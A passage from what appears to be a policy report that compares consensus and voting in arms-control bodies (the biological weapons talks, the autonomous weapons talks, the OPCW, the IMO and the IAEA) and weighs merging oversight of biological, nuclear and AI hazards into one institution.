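The convention forbids members from helping anyone make biological weapons, but promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The same fermenter can be used for either purpose, so exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves which sales to refuse. Some importing countries, including Iran, regard many refusals as disguised sanctions and want a way to challenge them. Members have argued about this for decades, and no text has satisfied everyone. The WHO's talks on sharing pathogens are similarly divided over access. Member states now hope to finish those talks by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

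Scientific advice is much less controversial. The proposed mechanism would include a committee of up to 25 experts, temporary groups on particular topics, and annual reports to members. In August delegates settled its reporting schedule and several other details. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, singled out this progress in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), but described export controls as still deeply contested.

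The scientific mechanism nevertheless depends on the export dispute. Some delegations want scientific advice and cooperation to have equal prominence, so negotiators have advanced the two mechanisms at the same pace and even reordered paragraphs to make the two decisions match. Both are annexes to the same report. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and nobody is bound by any part of the report unless members adopt all of it. On the last day in August, delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers and one of its two sub-paragraphs. The other remained open, and any member that cared enough about it could block the scientific mechanism as well.

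A 2024 plan could have avoided this by calling a special conference to adopt the two mechanisms without waiting for the harder subjects. That plan also needed consensus. Russia blocked it near the end of that December's session by citing an interpretation of the group's mandate that almost no other member shared, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

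An even smaller dispute, over how observers take part, has blocked the annual meetings. Russia has objected to the rules on observers since 2022, so members have been unable to adopt rules of procedure or hold a substantive meeting. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a meeting scheduled for three days. They could not adopt their programme of work or their rules, and they finished on the first day after fixing the dates for 2026. As a result, members have not properly discussed two unrelated matters, the budget and the support unit's annual report, since the 2022 review conference.

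Guthrie names Russia and Iran most often as objectors, but the United States objected too. In August it opposed letting the cooperation fund take money from non-member donors such as the European Union. It was also the only delegation to hold out against compromise wording on the choice of scientific experts. Iran has fairly consistently wanted all seven subjects treated equally. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every objection is sabotage, or that a merged body could solve the problem by bypassing two difficult members.

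Simple arithmetic shows why packages are fragile. Suppose ten points remain open and each has an independent 90% chance of ending without an objection. If members decide each point separately, they can expect to adopt nine. If all ten must succeed together, the chance of adopting any of them is only 35%. With thirty such points, ten for each of three hazards, the chance falls to about 4%.

This calculation assumes that the points are independent, and in a negotiation they seldom are. A state may accept something it dislikes on verification in return for something it wants on cooperation. James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding issues can create room for an agreement as well as destroy it. The working group may be an example of both. Many developing countries would have had little reason to support a scientific mechanism on its own, so without the link the text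 might never have been nearly finished.

### What AI and nuclear bargaining might add

A merged body would give states more subjects to negotiate over, and some of these would complement each other. Nuclear diplomacy already relies on states accepting inspections in exchange for help with peaceful technology. The biological convention promises similar help but has little money for it, and members now plan to pay for its cooperation fund through voluntary contributions. If a merged body could also offer poorer countries computing power, AI training or medical isotopes, it might persuade some of them to accept checks on laboratories.

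The export dispute would probably get worse, however. In biology it concerns fermenters, pathogens and know-how. A combined body would extend it to uranium enrichment and to advanced chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. A government willing to let others question its refusal to sell a fermenter might no longer agree if the same wording could later apply to chips. The biological text would then have to wait while governments argued over a precedent worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

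Iran has been in dispute with the IAEA about its nuclear programme for more than two decades. If a joint board worked by consensus, Iran could block a biological work programme until the board softened its position on nuclear inspections. Another state could use the same tactic against Iran. At present the IAEA's board can settle such matters by vote. A merged body could keep that rule for nuclear questions, but its founders would have to write it into the treaty. The failed plan for a special conference suggests that members will not easily separate the subjects later.

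Separate institutions are still subject to politics and still compete for diplomats' time. A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several international forums and mentioned the convention by name. The chairman had wanted informal talks every month between February and August, but CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) noted that the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would occupy many of the same diplomats from late April to late May. Separation does prevent a formal link, in which a decision on one hazard cannot take effect until members have settled another.

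Separate bodies can also have different memberships. Israel belongs to the IAEA but has neither signed nor ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, and Egypt has signed without ratifying. A single board would either give both countries a say over obligations they have not accepted or exclude them from discussions of nuclear matters that concern them.

### Who would resist a merger

The support unit is the most obvious existing body for a merger to absorb, and it has no power to resist. It cannot vote, members must approve its budget, and they could let its mandate expire in 2027. Its staff might not want to resist either. They might lose direct contact with the convention's members, but they would gain colleagues and more secure jobs. The unit has helped negotiators estimate the costs of the two new mechanisms, which would bring it more work and more staff.

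UNODA would have only a small incentive to oppose the move, because it houses the unit it would lose but does not pay for it. Diplomats in Geneva have somewhat more at stake. If biological oversight moved to Vienna, their missions would lose a subject that some of them know well, along with the chairmanships that go with it. That expertise is limited, however, because governments move their diplomats every few years. Perhaps only a handful of the delegates present in February 2026 had been through the training on scientific advice that preceded the 2022 conference. Neither group is on record as campaigning against a larger institution, though nobody has seriously proposed one that would threaten them.

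Resistance is most likely to come from states, and the December 2024 debate showed what they would disagree about. The United States proposed a lean organisation costing some €41 million a year, about half as much as the OPCW. It would run compulsory "familiarisation visits" to biodefence sites and to the most secure laboratories. Kazakhstan put forward the third version of its plan for an International Agency for Biological Security. Russia said it could support such an agency if the agency reported to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Other delegations replied that any organisation should be a separate body that answers to the convention's members.

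This is a disagreement about control, and only loosely a case of turf resistance, because none of these governments was defending an existing office. A merger would make the disagreement harder to settle, because one board would have to satisfy states that want biology under the Security Council, states that want it under all 189 members, and states that are content with the IAEA's much smaller board for nuclear matters. Defence ministries with secret biodefence work and trade ministries that issue export licences would have further objections, and could raise them through their own delegations without appearing to defend their turf.

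The American proposal also shows that governments change their minds. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol partly because it objected to visits to its facilities, and in 2024 it proposed compulsory visits. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention, though he gave few details. The following August his delegation raised questions about whether verification measures should be legally binding. A permanent organisation might have been able to secure an agreement at one of the favourable moments, but a working group with five days left could easily miss such an opportunity.

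### The case for joining a stronger body

The convention's weakness is also the best reason to merge it with a larger institution. It has only four posts, so it has much less to lose from a badly designed merger than the IAEA does. A larger institution could give it specialists, laboratories and a legal status that members would not have to renew. It could also keep experienced scientists on staff as diplomats came and went. In February members agreed on a paragraph that would enlarge the support unit, but they left the number of new posts blank. Approving a few transfers within a large secretariat would be much easier politically.

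A merger could also make ordinary cooperation easier. Delegates in February could not agree on whether to name the WHO as a body that the scientific mechanism might consult. The WHO and the IAEA both had to apply for observer status at the annual meeting, which the question of observers had paralysed. Biologists and AI specialists in one secretariat could talk to each other directly. Smaller countries might also benefit, since some could send only one delegate in August and could not follow all the parallel groups. But that would require the merged body to hold fewer meetings, and a body responsible for three hazards might hold more.

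Nearly all of these gains come from having more staff and money, which members could supply without a merger. Guthrie puts the cost of the first reforms at two to three times the convention's current budget. Three times Ord's figure for that budget would be about $4 million, roughly a twentieth of what the OPCW spends. Governments that hesitate over such a sum, or insist that international budgets must not grow, would be unlikely to fund a biological division generously just because it was part of a larger organization. The negotiators have meanwhile modelled parts of their scientific mechanism on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board without joining the OPCW.

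Inspectors need the consent of the state concerned to enter a laboratory, and hiring more staff would not change that. Bringing the convention into the IAEA would not extend the agency's nuclear inspection rights to biology either. A merger that kept the consensus rule could therefore give the convention better administrative support without ending its deadlock, which would then be tied to AI and nuclear oversight.

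A merger could also leave states with no other forum when negotiations stall. Some delegates have begun to talk privately about using a different forum to strengthen controls on biological weapons. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use. The protocol covers much less than the convention, because it does not forbid states to develop or stockpile such weapons. But it contains no promise of peaceful cooperation, so members could set up scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks without first settling the argument over exports. They would lose that option if a single treaty replaced both agreements.

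## Autonomous weapons talks and the chemical weapons organisation: consensus compared with voting

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have also begun to consider moving the talks to another forum. These weapons select and attack targets without a person ordering each strike. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 members decide by consensus, and in November 2026 they still could not agree to negotiate binding rules. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, has many of the same members and also seeks consensus, but it can vote when consensus fails. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the consensus rule from that of the members' disagreements.

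### Twelve years of mandates

Experts met informally in Geneva for a few days a year from 2014 to 2016. A review conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, but the UN had to cancel the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because too many members were behind with their dues. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles that the group had drafted. According to the principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and the convention is an appropriate forum for the subject.

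At the next review conference, in December 2021, dozens of states asked for treaty negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and members agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. The first five days had no formal status because Russia refused to adopt the agenda, complaining that flight bans had kept its experts away.

In November 2023, members gave the group a more specific mandate: to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Dutch chairman produced a draft and revised it from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 46 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft by the end of 2025, and 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were members of the convention, about 55% of its membership.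 Russia spoke more often than any other state at the March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active countries there, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

The group finished its work on 5 September, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Campaigners thought the United States and Russia had badly weakened the text. Even so, it was the first time the members had agreed on a definition, twelve years after they started talks.

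### The review conference of November 2026

The conference that was to decide what to do with this text opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. The dispute was about observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia has paralysed the annual meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention with a similar objection, so having separate treaties did not prevent the dispute from affecting both.

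Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported them early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. On Friday night, the "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. the reference to prohibitions was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

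Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so some of the detail may be one-sided. The Associated Press reported much the same result. Members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They will again need consensus to adopt whatever they produce. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* named Israel as an opponent alongside Russia and the United States.

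The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That view is defensible, since the 2023 mandate covered only "elements" and the new one covers an instrument with a date. But the majority dropped nearly everything it had asked for to get the mandate, with almost no concessions from Russia.

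### The votes in New York

In the UN General Assembly every state has one vote and none has a veto. Its disarmament committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first received 164 votes, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The second received 161, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opponents. Support fell to 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and rose to 163 in October 2026, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

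Which states vote against the resolutions matters more than these totals. The United States did not oppose the 2024 resolution, but it voted against the next one in the full Assembly, as did Israel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports a vote of 164 to 6. China abstained in each of the first three years. The states most likely to build these weapons in large numbers were therefore mostly outside the majority.

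The resolutions also asked for little. The 2024 text arranged informal talks in New York the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The 2025 text encouraged further exchanges and called on the convention's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The majority could have voted to open treaty talks, but it sent the matter back to the convention, the only forum where Russia could block it.

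The Assembly has opened treaty talks by vote before, when it decided in December 2016 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Talks began the following March, and 122 states adopted the treaty in July 2017. By October 2025, 74 states had joined, but none of them had nuclear weapons. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could probably get a text as quickly, but they would have to give up hope that Russia or the United States would sign it soon. The treaty might still be useful, because a widely accepted ban can make a weapon harder to sell and embarrassing to use. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, and he called for them again three days after the conference closed, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

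### What AI did in the meantime

"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the working group on biological weapons. Two measures give an idea of how much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Neither measure existed when the talks began, so the first two rows of the table use older milestones.

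| Year | Autonomous weapons talks | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First informal meeting of experts | The best program mislabels 6.7% of photographs in a standard test, against about 5.1% for a trained person |
| 2016 | Members create a formal expert group | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players |
| 2019 | Eleven non-binding principles | GPT-2: software tasks of about two seconds |
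| 2023 | Mandate to draft elements of an instrument | GPT-4: software tasks of about five minutes |
| 2025 | 44 states submit a paper calling for negotiations on the draft | GPT-5: software tasks of a little over two hours; Remote Labor Index: 2.5% |
| 2026 | Agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Remote Labor Index: 41.3% |

The length of task that a model could handle grew about 150-fold in the four years between the guiding principles and the next substantial mandate. It grew roughly another 27-fold in less than two years, before the group had finished its draft. The last figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, roughly the time between two annual meetings of the convention. That increase depends partly on a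 single model run at high effort, but two other leading models in Anthropic's table scored about 21%, which is still eight times the best result of a year earlier.

The new mandate lasts two years. If the index rose in the first year by as many points as it has just gained, it would reach about 80%, and by 2028 its tasks might be too easy to distinguish new models from one another. Delegates would then be finishing a text they began when AI still failed at most freelance projects.

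These numbers should be applied to weapons with care, because freelance projects have little in common with drone strikes. A rule that a person must be able to understand and stop an attack would mean much the same in 2028 as in 2014, however capable the software. Definitions tied to particular technical features would become outdated sooner. A treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would probably depend on numerical thresholds, which become outdated fastest, so a twelve-year negotiation would damage it much more than it would damage a ban on a type of weapon.

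Delay in regulating autonomous weapons is harmful mainly because governments are less willing to give up weapons they have already built than ones they don't yet have. In 2014 these weapons were mostly hypothetical. By 2026, according to activists cited by the Associated Press, armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though they were not in widespread use.

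### The chemical weapons organisation's vote of 2018

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, members are supposed to seek consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot reach it at their annual conference, the chairman must delay the vote for 24 hours and try again to reach it. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, and abstentions do not count.

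Members rarely used this power on important questions until June 2018. An international team had been investigating who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but its authority came from the UN Security Council, and Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. OPCW inspectors could still establish that someone had used chlorine or sarin, but they had no mandate to say who. After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain called a special conference and proposed that the OPCW's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

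The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 71 needed. Under the Biological Weapons Convention's rules, any one of the 24 opponents could have stopped it. In April 2020 the new investigators reported that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. They later blamed it for other attacks, including the one at Douma that killed 43 people, and blamed the Islamic State for an attack in 2015. In 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

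Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the vote had stretched the treaty beyond what its members had accepted. Russia and its allies then opposed the budget that paid for the investigators. Members had usually agreed on the budget by consensus, but in November 2018 the conference adopted it by 99 votes to 27. The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document, and in 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win a seat on the organisation's Executive Council.

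It is hard to say how much of this polarisation the voting caused. Relations between Russia and the West were deteriorating everywhere, and meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention became just as bitter although its members never voted. The chemical weapons organisation became a less pleasant place to work, but it kept functioning. No member has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors continued to supervise the destruction of declared stockpiles until the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. But the votes could not make Syria comply, because the power to impose sanctions and authorise force remained with the Security Council.

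### Twenty months to add nerve agents to a list

The treaty's annex lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. It had not changed since the negotiators wrote it, although a Soviet chemist had revealed the existence of a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, in the early 1990s. Governments had avoided the subject, partly for fear of publicising the formulas. After the Salisbury poisoning, which used one of these agents, they could no longer avoid it.

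In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichoks to the annex, which has a quick procedure for such changes. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change, the change is approved unless a member objects within another 90 days. It then takes effect 180 days after the director notifies members of the approval. The Council endorsed the proposal in January 2019, but Russia, which had put forward its own list, objected within the 90 days.

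An objection sends the proposal to the full conference, which can still approve it by a two-thirds majority. In this case a vote was not needed, because Russia revised its list and the others accepted it. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, just under 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objection they would have taken effect in about October 2019, so one powerful state delayed the changes by roughly eight months. Russia probably had more reason to compromise because it knew that it could lose a vote, but it also got most of what it wanted on the list.

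### Tacit acceptance at sea

The 90-day rule is a form of tacit acceptance, under which a technical change binds every member by a fixed date unless enough members object. Ordinarily, a government must ratify an amendment before being bound by it, and a government that merely forgets to do so delays all the others. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, had this problem with its 1960 convention on safety at sea. Members adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none came into force because too few governments got round to accepting them.

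Under the 1974 version of the convention, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the organisation's members decided that ships and ports needed security plans and trained security officers. A conference adopted the rules in December 2002, and the period for objections ended on 1 January 2004. The rules took effect that July, about 31 months after the first formal request and less than 19 months after adoption. The WHO uses a comparable opt-out for its health regulations.

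American pressure helped. Congress had passed a port security law in November 2002, and foreign shipowners had good reason to prefer one set of international rules to the different demands each port might make. Tacit acceptance prevented delays caused by inattention, but there was little opposition to overcome.

Tacit acceptance is also still slow by the standards of AI. A proposal to the maritime organisation normally circulates for six months, waits at least a year for objections and takes effect six months later, a total of at least two years. The chemical procedure takes about a year if nobody objects, and in that time the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 40%. An AI treaty with thresholds in its annex would need a quicker procedure, such as letting a technical committee change the thresholds at once and giving members the right to reverse the change afterwards. Tacit acceptance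 also applies only to states that have already ratified the main treaty, so it could not have helped the delegates in Geneva.

### The removal of José Bustani

Voting also allowed the OPCW's largest contributor to have the organisation's director removed. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the organisation since 1997, and members had unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a term due to end in 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanagement and of seeking inappropriate roles for the organisation. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and weakened the case for an invasion. The organisation did have serious financial trouble, but late American payments had contributed to it.

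Bustani refused to resign. In March the United States asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence and lost, with 17 votes in favour when it needed 28 of the Council's 41 members. It then called a special conference, where it needed two-thirds of those voting yes or no. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so the votes of about a third of the members were enough. Delegates had heard that the United States might stop paying or leave, and many seem to have decided that the organisation mattered more than its director.

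In July 2003, an international tribunal that hears staff complaints against the OPCW and many similar bodies ruled that the director's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but his successor had already been in office for a year. The tribunal held that letting members dismiss a director at will would violate the independence of international civil servants.

Under a consensus rule, Brazil alone could have blocked Bustani's dismissal. Voting later allowed members to identify Syria's air force as responsible for chemical attacks, but it also made the organisation's leadership easier to capture. A merged body would have one director for three hazards, so a large funder angry about AI inspections could remove the person who also oversees nuclear and biological work. The body's founders could reduce this risk by requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members for a dismissal, as the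 OPCW's Council does for its decisions, and by allowing dismissal only for misconduct that an independent panel has confirmed.

### Where the delay comes from

Centralisation explains little of the slowness in these cases. The expert group on autonomous weapons dealt with one subject, had its own chairman and did not have to trade concessions with negotiators on another hazard, but it took twelve years to agree on a definition. The maritime organisation handles safety, pollution and security together, and its security rules took less than three years.

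The consensus rule explains more. Under the OPCW's rules, the November conference would probably have opened negotiations on a protocol, because the majority was so large, and Russia could not have held up Monday's work over observers. But a vote could not have made the most important objectors join, as with the biological protocol in 2001. The General Assembly's majority could also have already started talks on such a treaty, but did not.

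In two cases the politics changed while the rules stayed the same, and both suggest that disagreement among powerful states matters most. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The agreement took less than two years of formal preparation, in the same forum that later stalled on autonomous weapons. The United States had opposed a ban until that year, when the Pentagon changed its policy. Blinding lasers were also much less valuable than autonomous weapons, which made them easier to give up.

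The maritime organisation is a large specialised agency with majority voting and tacit acceptance, but its plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions stalled much as the Geneva talks had. In April 2025 its members approved the plan by 63 votes to 16 and expected to bring it into force through tacit acceptance. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. That October, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

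A merged body's voting rule would therefore matter most after the major powers had accepted its basic treaty. Votes could then keep lists and thresholds up to date and prevent one government from blocking decisions over an unrelated grievance. The founders would have to include voting from the start, because states that benefit from a veto rarely agree to give it up later. They would also have to accept that a great power outvoted on AI might leave, which would also end the body's nuclear and biological inspections of that country.

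## The International Atomic Energy Agency: taking on new work and guarding old work

The IAEA already has a majority-voting rule, which the treaties on biological and autonomous weapons lack. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote. The board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and the budget by two-thirds, under the agency's statute as printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The outgoing board designates 13 members, mainly for their lead in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, elects the other 22.

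The IAEA would be the obvious candidate if governments wanted to build a merged body on an existing agency. Its roughly 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 checks in the field each year. It has also taken on new work several times, so its history shows how members who value the older work respond.

### An amendment that has waited since 1999

The statute covers only atomic energy, so giving the agency authority over AI or biology would almost certainly require amending it. Two-thirds of those voting at the General Conference must approve an amendment, and then two-thirds of all members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Members have approved four amendments on the size of the board, and each has taken longer to come into force than the one before.

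| Approved | In force | Board members | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1963 | from 23 to 25 | under 2 years |
| 1970 | 1973 | from 25 to 34 | about 3 years |
| 1984 | 1989 | from 34 to 35 | about 5 years |
| 1999 | not yet | from 35 to 43 | 27 years so far |

By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted the 1999 amendment, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The dates in that document show that 47 states had accepted it by August 2007, when it needed 96. The shortfall grew from 49 to 52 because the number required rises as members join. The United States has defended the amendment as the proper way to change the board, but the United States, Russia and China are not on the list of states that have accepted it.

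Indifference explains much of this, as it did with the maritime safety rules of the 1960s. But the amendment also has a second, more political condition. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces it to a dispute over Israel. The statute divides the world into eight areas for elections to the board, and in 1998 Arab members said they could accept almost any enlargement that did not place Israel in their area before there was peace in the Middle East. The compromise was that the board and the conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list assigning every member to an area. If all 35 board members vote, four can block the list. The two bodies have not yet adopted a list, so the addition of eight seats to the board still depends partly on the Arab-Israeli conflict.

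Founding a new AI agency would probably be easier than amending the IAEA's statute. The statute came into force when the eighteenth state ratified it in July 1957, nine months after the conference that adopted it. An amendment now needs almost seven times as many acceptances. A new agency could start with the states that were ready, but it would be one more separate body.

The IAEA can expand quickly when the new work is nuclear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it inspection duties in most of the world without a change to its statute. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, its board approved a large programme against nuclear terrorism.

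### Who pays

For 2024 and 2025 the agency asked members for a regular budget of €427.7 million a year, funded by assessed contributions. Mayhew and Kirsten (2023), in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, put this at 57% of the money the agency expected, with voluntary contributions making up most of the rest. Safeguards took 39% of the regular budget. Governments may give extra money for safeguards research and training, but the regular budget must pay for the inspections themselves, so no donor can choose which country gets inspected.

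Safeguards were once new work for the agency, and became its largest programme in the late 1970s as more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to accept inspection. Developing countries would have struggled to pay their share of the cost, so in 1971 members agreed that richer states would cover part of it. The agency later began to phase out this arrangement over periods of up to 25 years. AI inspections could start with a similar arrangement, since most of the sites would be in a few rich countries.

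The United States and China already have great influence over the agency's finances. Together they owe about 45% of its annual budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Director General, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) call the delays "bullying behaviour" in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The only penalty is that members lose their voting rights once they are more than two years behind. A merged body would have to inspect American and Chinese AI companies while waiting for money from their governments.

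### Nuclear security after 2001

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear and radioactive material from theft and sabotage. When the board approved the programme in 2002, members considered two compulsory and two voluntary ways of paying for it. They chose the least binding, a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund that did not suggest how much each member should give. Some members expected the work to move to compulsory assessed contributions eventually, but there has never been a consensus for this.

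Developing countries are the main opponents. They feared that security would displace technical cooperation, the programme that helps the agency's poorer members use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and industry. For many of them, it is the main reason to belong. The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of developing countries at the UN, has defended the programme for decades. When the agency's external auditor assumed that inspections, safety and security were its core activities, the G77 (2009) professed surprise and replied that promoting peaceful uses was the main purpose in the statute. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had some sympathy with this view. According to the United Nations record, he told the General Assembly in 2008 that people sometimes wrongly treated technical cooperation as an adjunct to the agency's real work.

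In its *Statement of the Group of 77 and China during the Informal Consultations* (2025), the G77 still insists that nuclear security should continue to rely only on voluntary money and should not undermine the priorities of technical cooperation. It is also concerned about plans to consider safety, security and safeguards together when companies design new reactors. Members that are wary of integrating three kinds of nuclear work are unlikely to welcome combining nuclear oversight with oversight of pathogens and AI models.

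This is a fair test of agenda crowding, because an urgent new subject joined an older one under the same board and director. There is little sign that the older one lost money:

- Technical cooperation was short of money long before 2001. A United Nations (2000) record says that contributions to its main fund had averaged only 85% of the target over the previous 15 years.
- As of 2023, the agency had last had to reduce the programme because of disappointing contributions in 2011.
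- The regular budget for managing technical cooperation rose from €23.6 million in 2014 to €29.4 million in 2023, or by 25%, slightly more than the regular budget as a whole. Safety and security together stayed at about a tenth of the total.

The last comparison begins twelve years after the expansion and covers the cost of running the programme, not the aid itself, so it could miss an early loss. Donors might also have given more to technical cooperation if nobody had asked them for security money. But these figures do not show the fall in funding that developing countries feared.

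Developing countries may have kept safeguards from crowding out technical cooperation. Because the budget needs a two-thirds majority, twelve of the board's 35 members can block it, and developing countries easily have that many seats. A report by PNNL, a US government laboratory, calls the result a "de-facto linkage" between growth in technical cooperation and growth in the rest of the regular budget. Western governments that want more inspectors also have to pay for more cancer treatment and crop research. Trevor Findlay, an arms control scholar, has proposed a grand bargain to undo the link between funding for technical cooperation, safeguards and security, which a Belfer Center publication calls a "Gordian knot".

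The new work suffered most from this protection. According to the IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund*, only 26 donors gave to the fund between 2020 and 2024, although the agency has about 180 members. Carlson and Tilemann warn that such donations can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. In a merged body, supporters of the nuclear and biological divisions might also insist that AI oversight be funded by donations. AI inspectors would then depend on the few governments rich enough to pay, which are largely the ones whose companies the inspectors would be checking.

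States might not defend biological work as they defended technical cooperation. More than a hundred states receive technical help from the agency and will vote to keep it. Help with vaccines and laboratories would attract similar support, but few governments would fight for a budget to have their own laboratories inspected.

### Grossi's doubts about AI governance

In July 2026 Grossi told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, "I am not a great supporter of what some call AI governance" (translated from the published Russian). He thought it almost impossible to keep track of what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. He also called for a practical approach with some common criteria, and for work with the leading companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", much as the IAEA works with Rosatom,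 Russia's state nuclear company. RIA Novosti's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), says that he came out against global control of AI, which goes further than his words.

Grossi's stated reason was that the task was unmanageable, and he does not appear to have been protecting the IAEA's mandate. Nobody had proposed taking anything away from the agency, and a director who wanted to expand it would have welcomed the new subject. Hans Blix's objection to a single weapons inspectorate was more plausibly a defence of the agency's mandate.

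Grossi also had his campaign for UN Secretary-General to consider. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate, and three of them are the countries he named. None of the three was likely to prefer a candidate who promised to inspect its AI companies. His remark was about AI governance in general, so we cannot infer from it how he would respond if members offered the agency a narrow task, such as counting advanced chips, and the money to do it.

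Some evidence points the other way. Common criteria and guarantees from companies would be a modest form of oversight, and Grossi offered his agency's practice as the model. The IAEA has also been willing to take on unfamiliar work. It has kept staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine during the war and published more than 360 reports on conditions there, and it monitors the water that Japan releases from the damaged reactors at Fukushima. But both tasks are nuclear work, which its staff understand and its statute allows.

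### Iran: a nuclear dispute tied to other disputes

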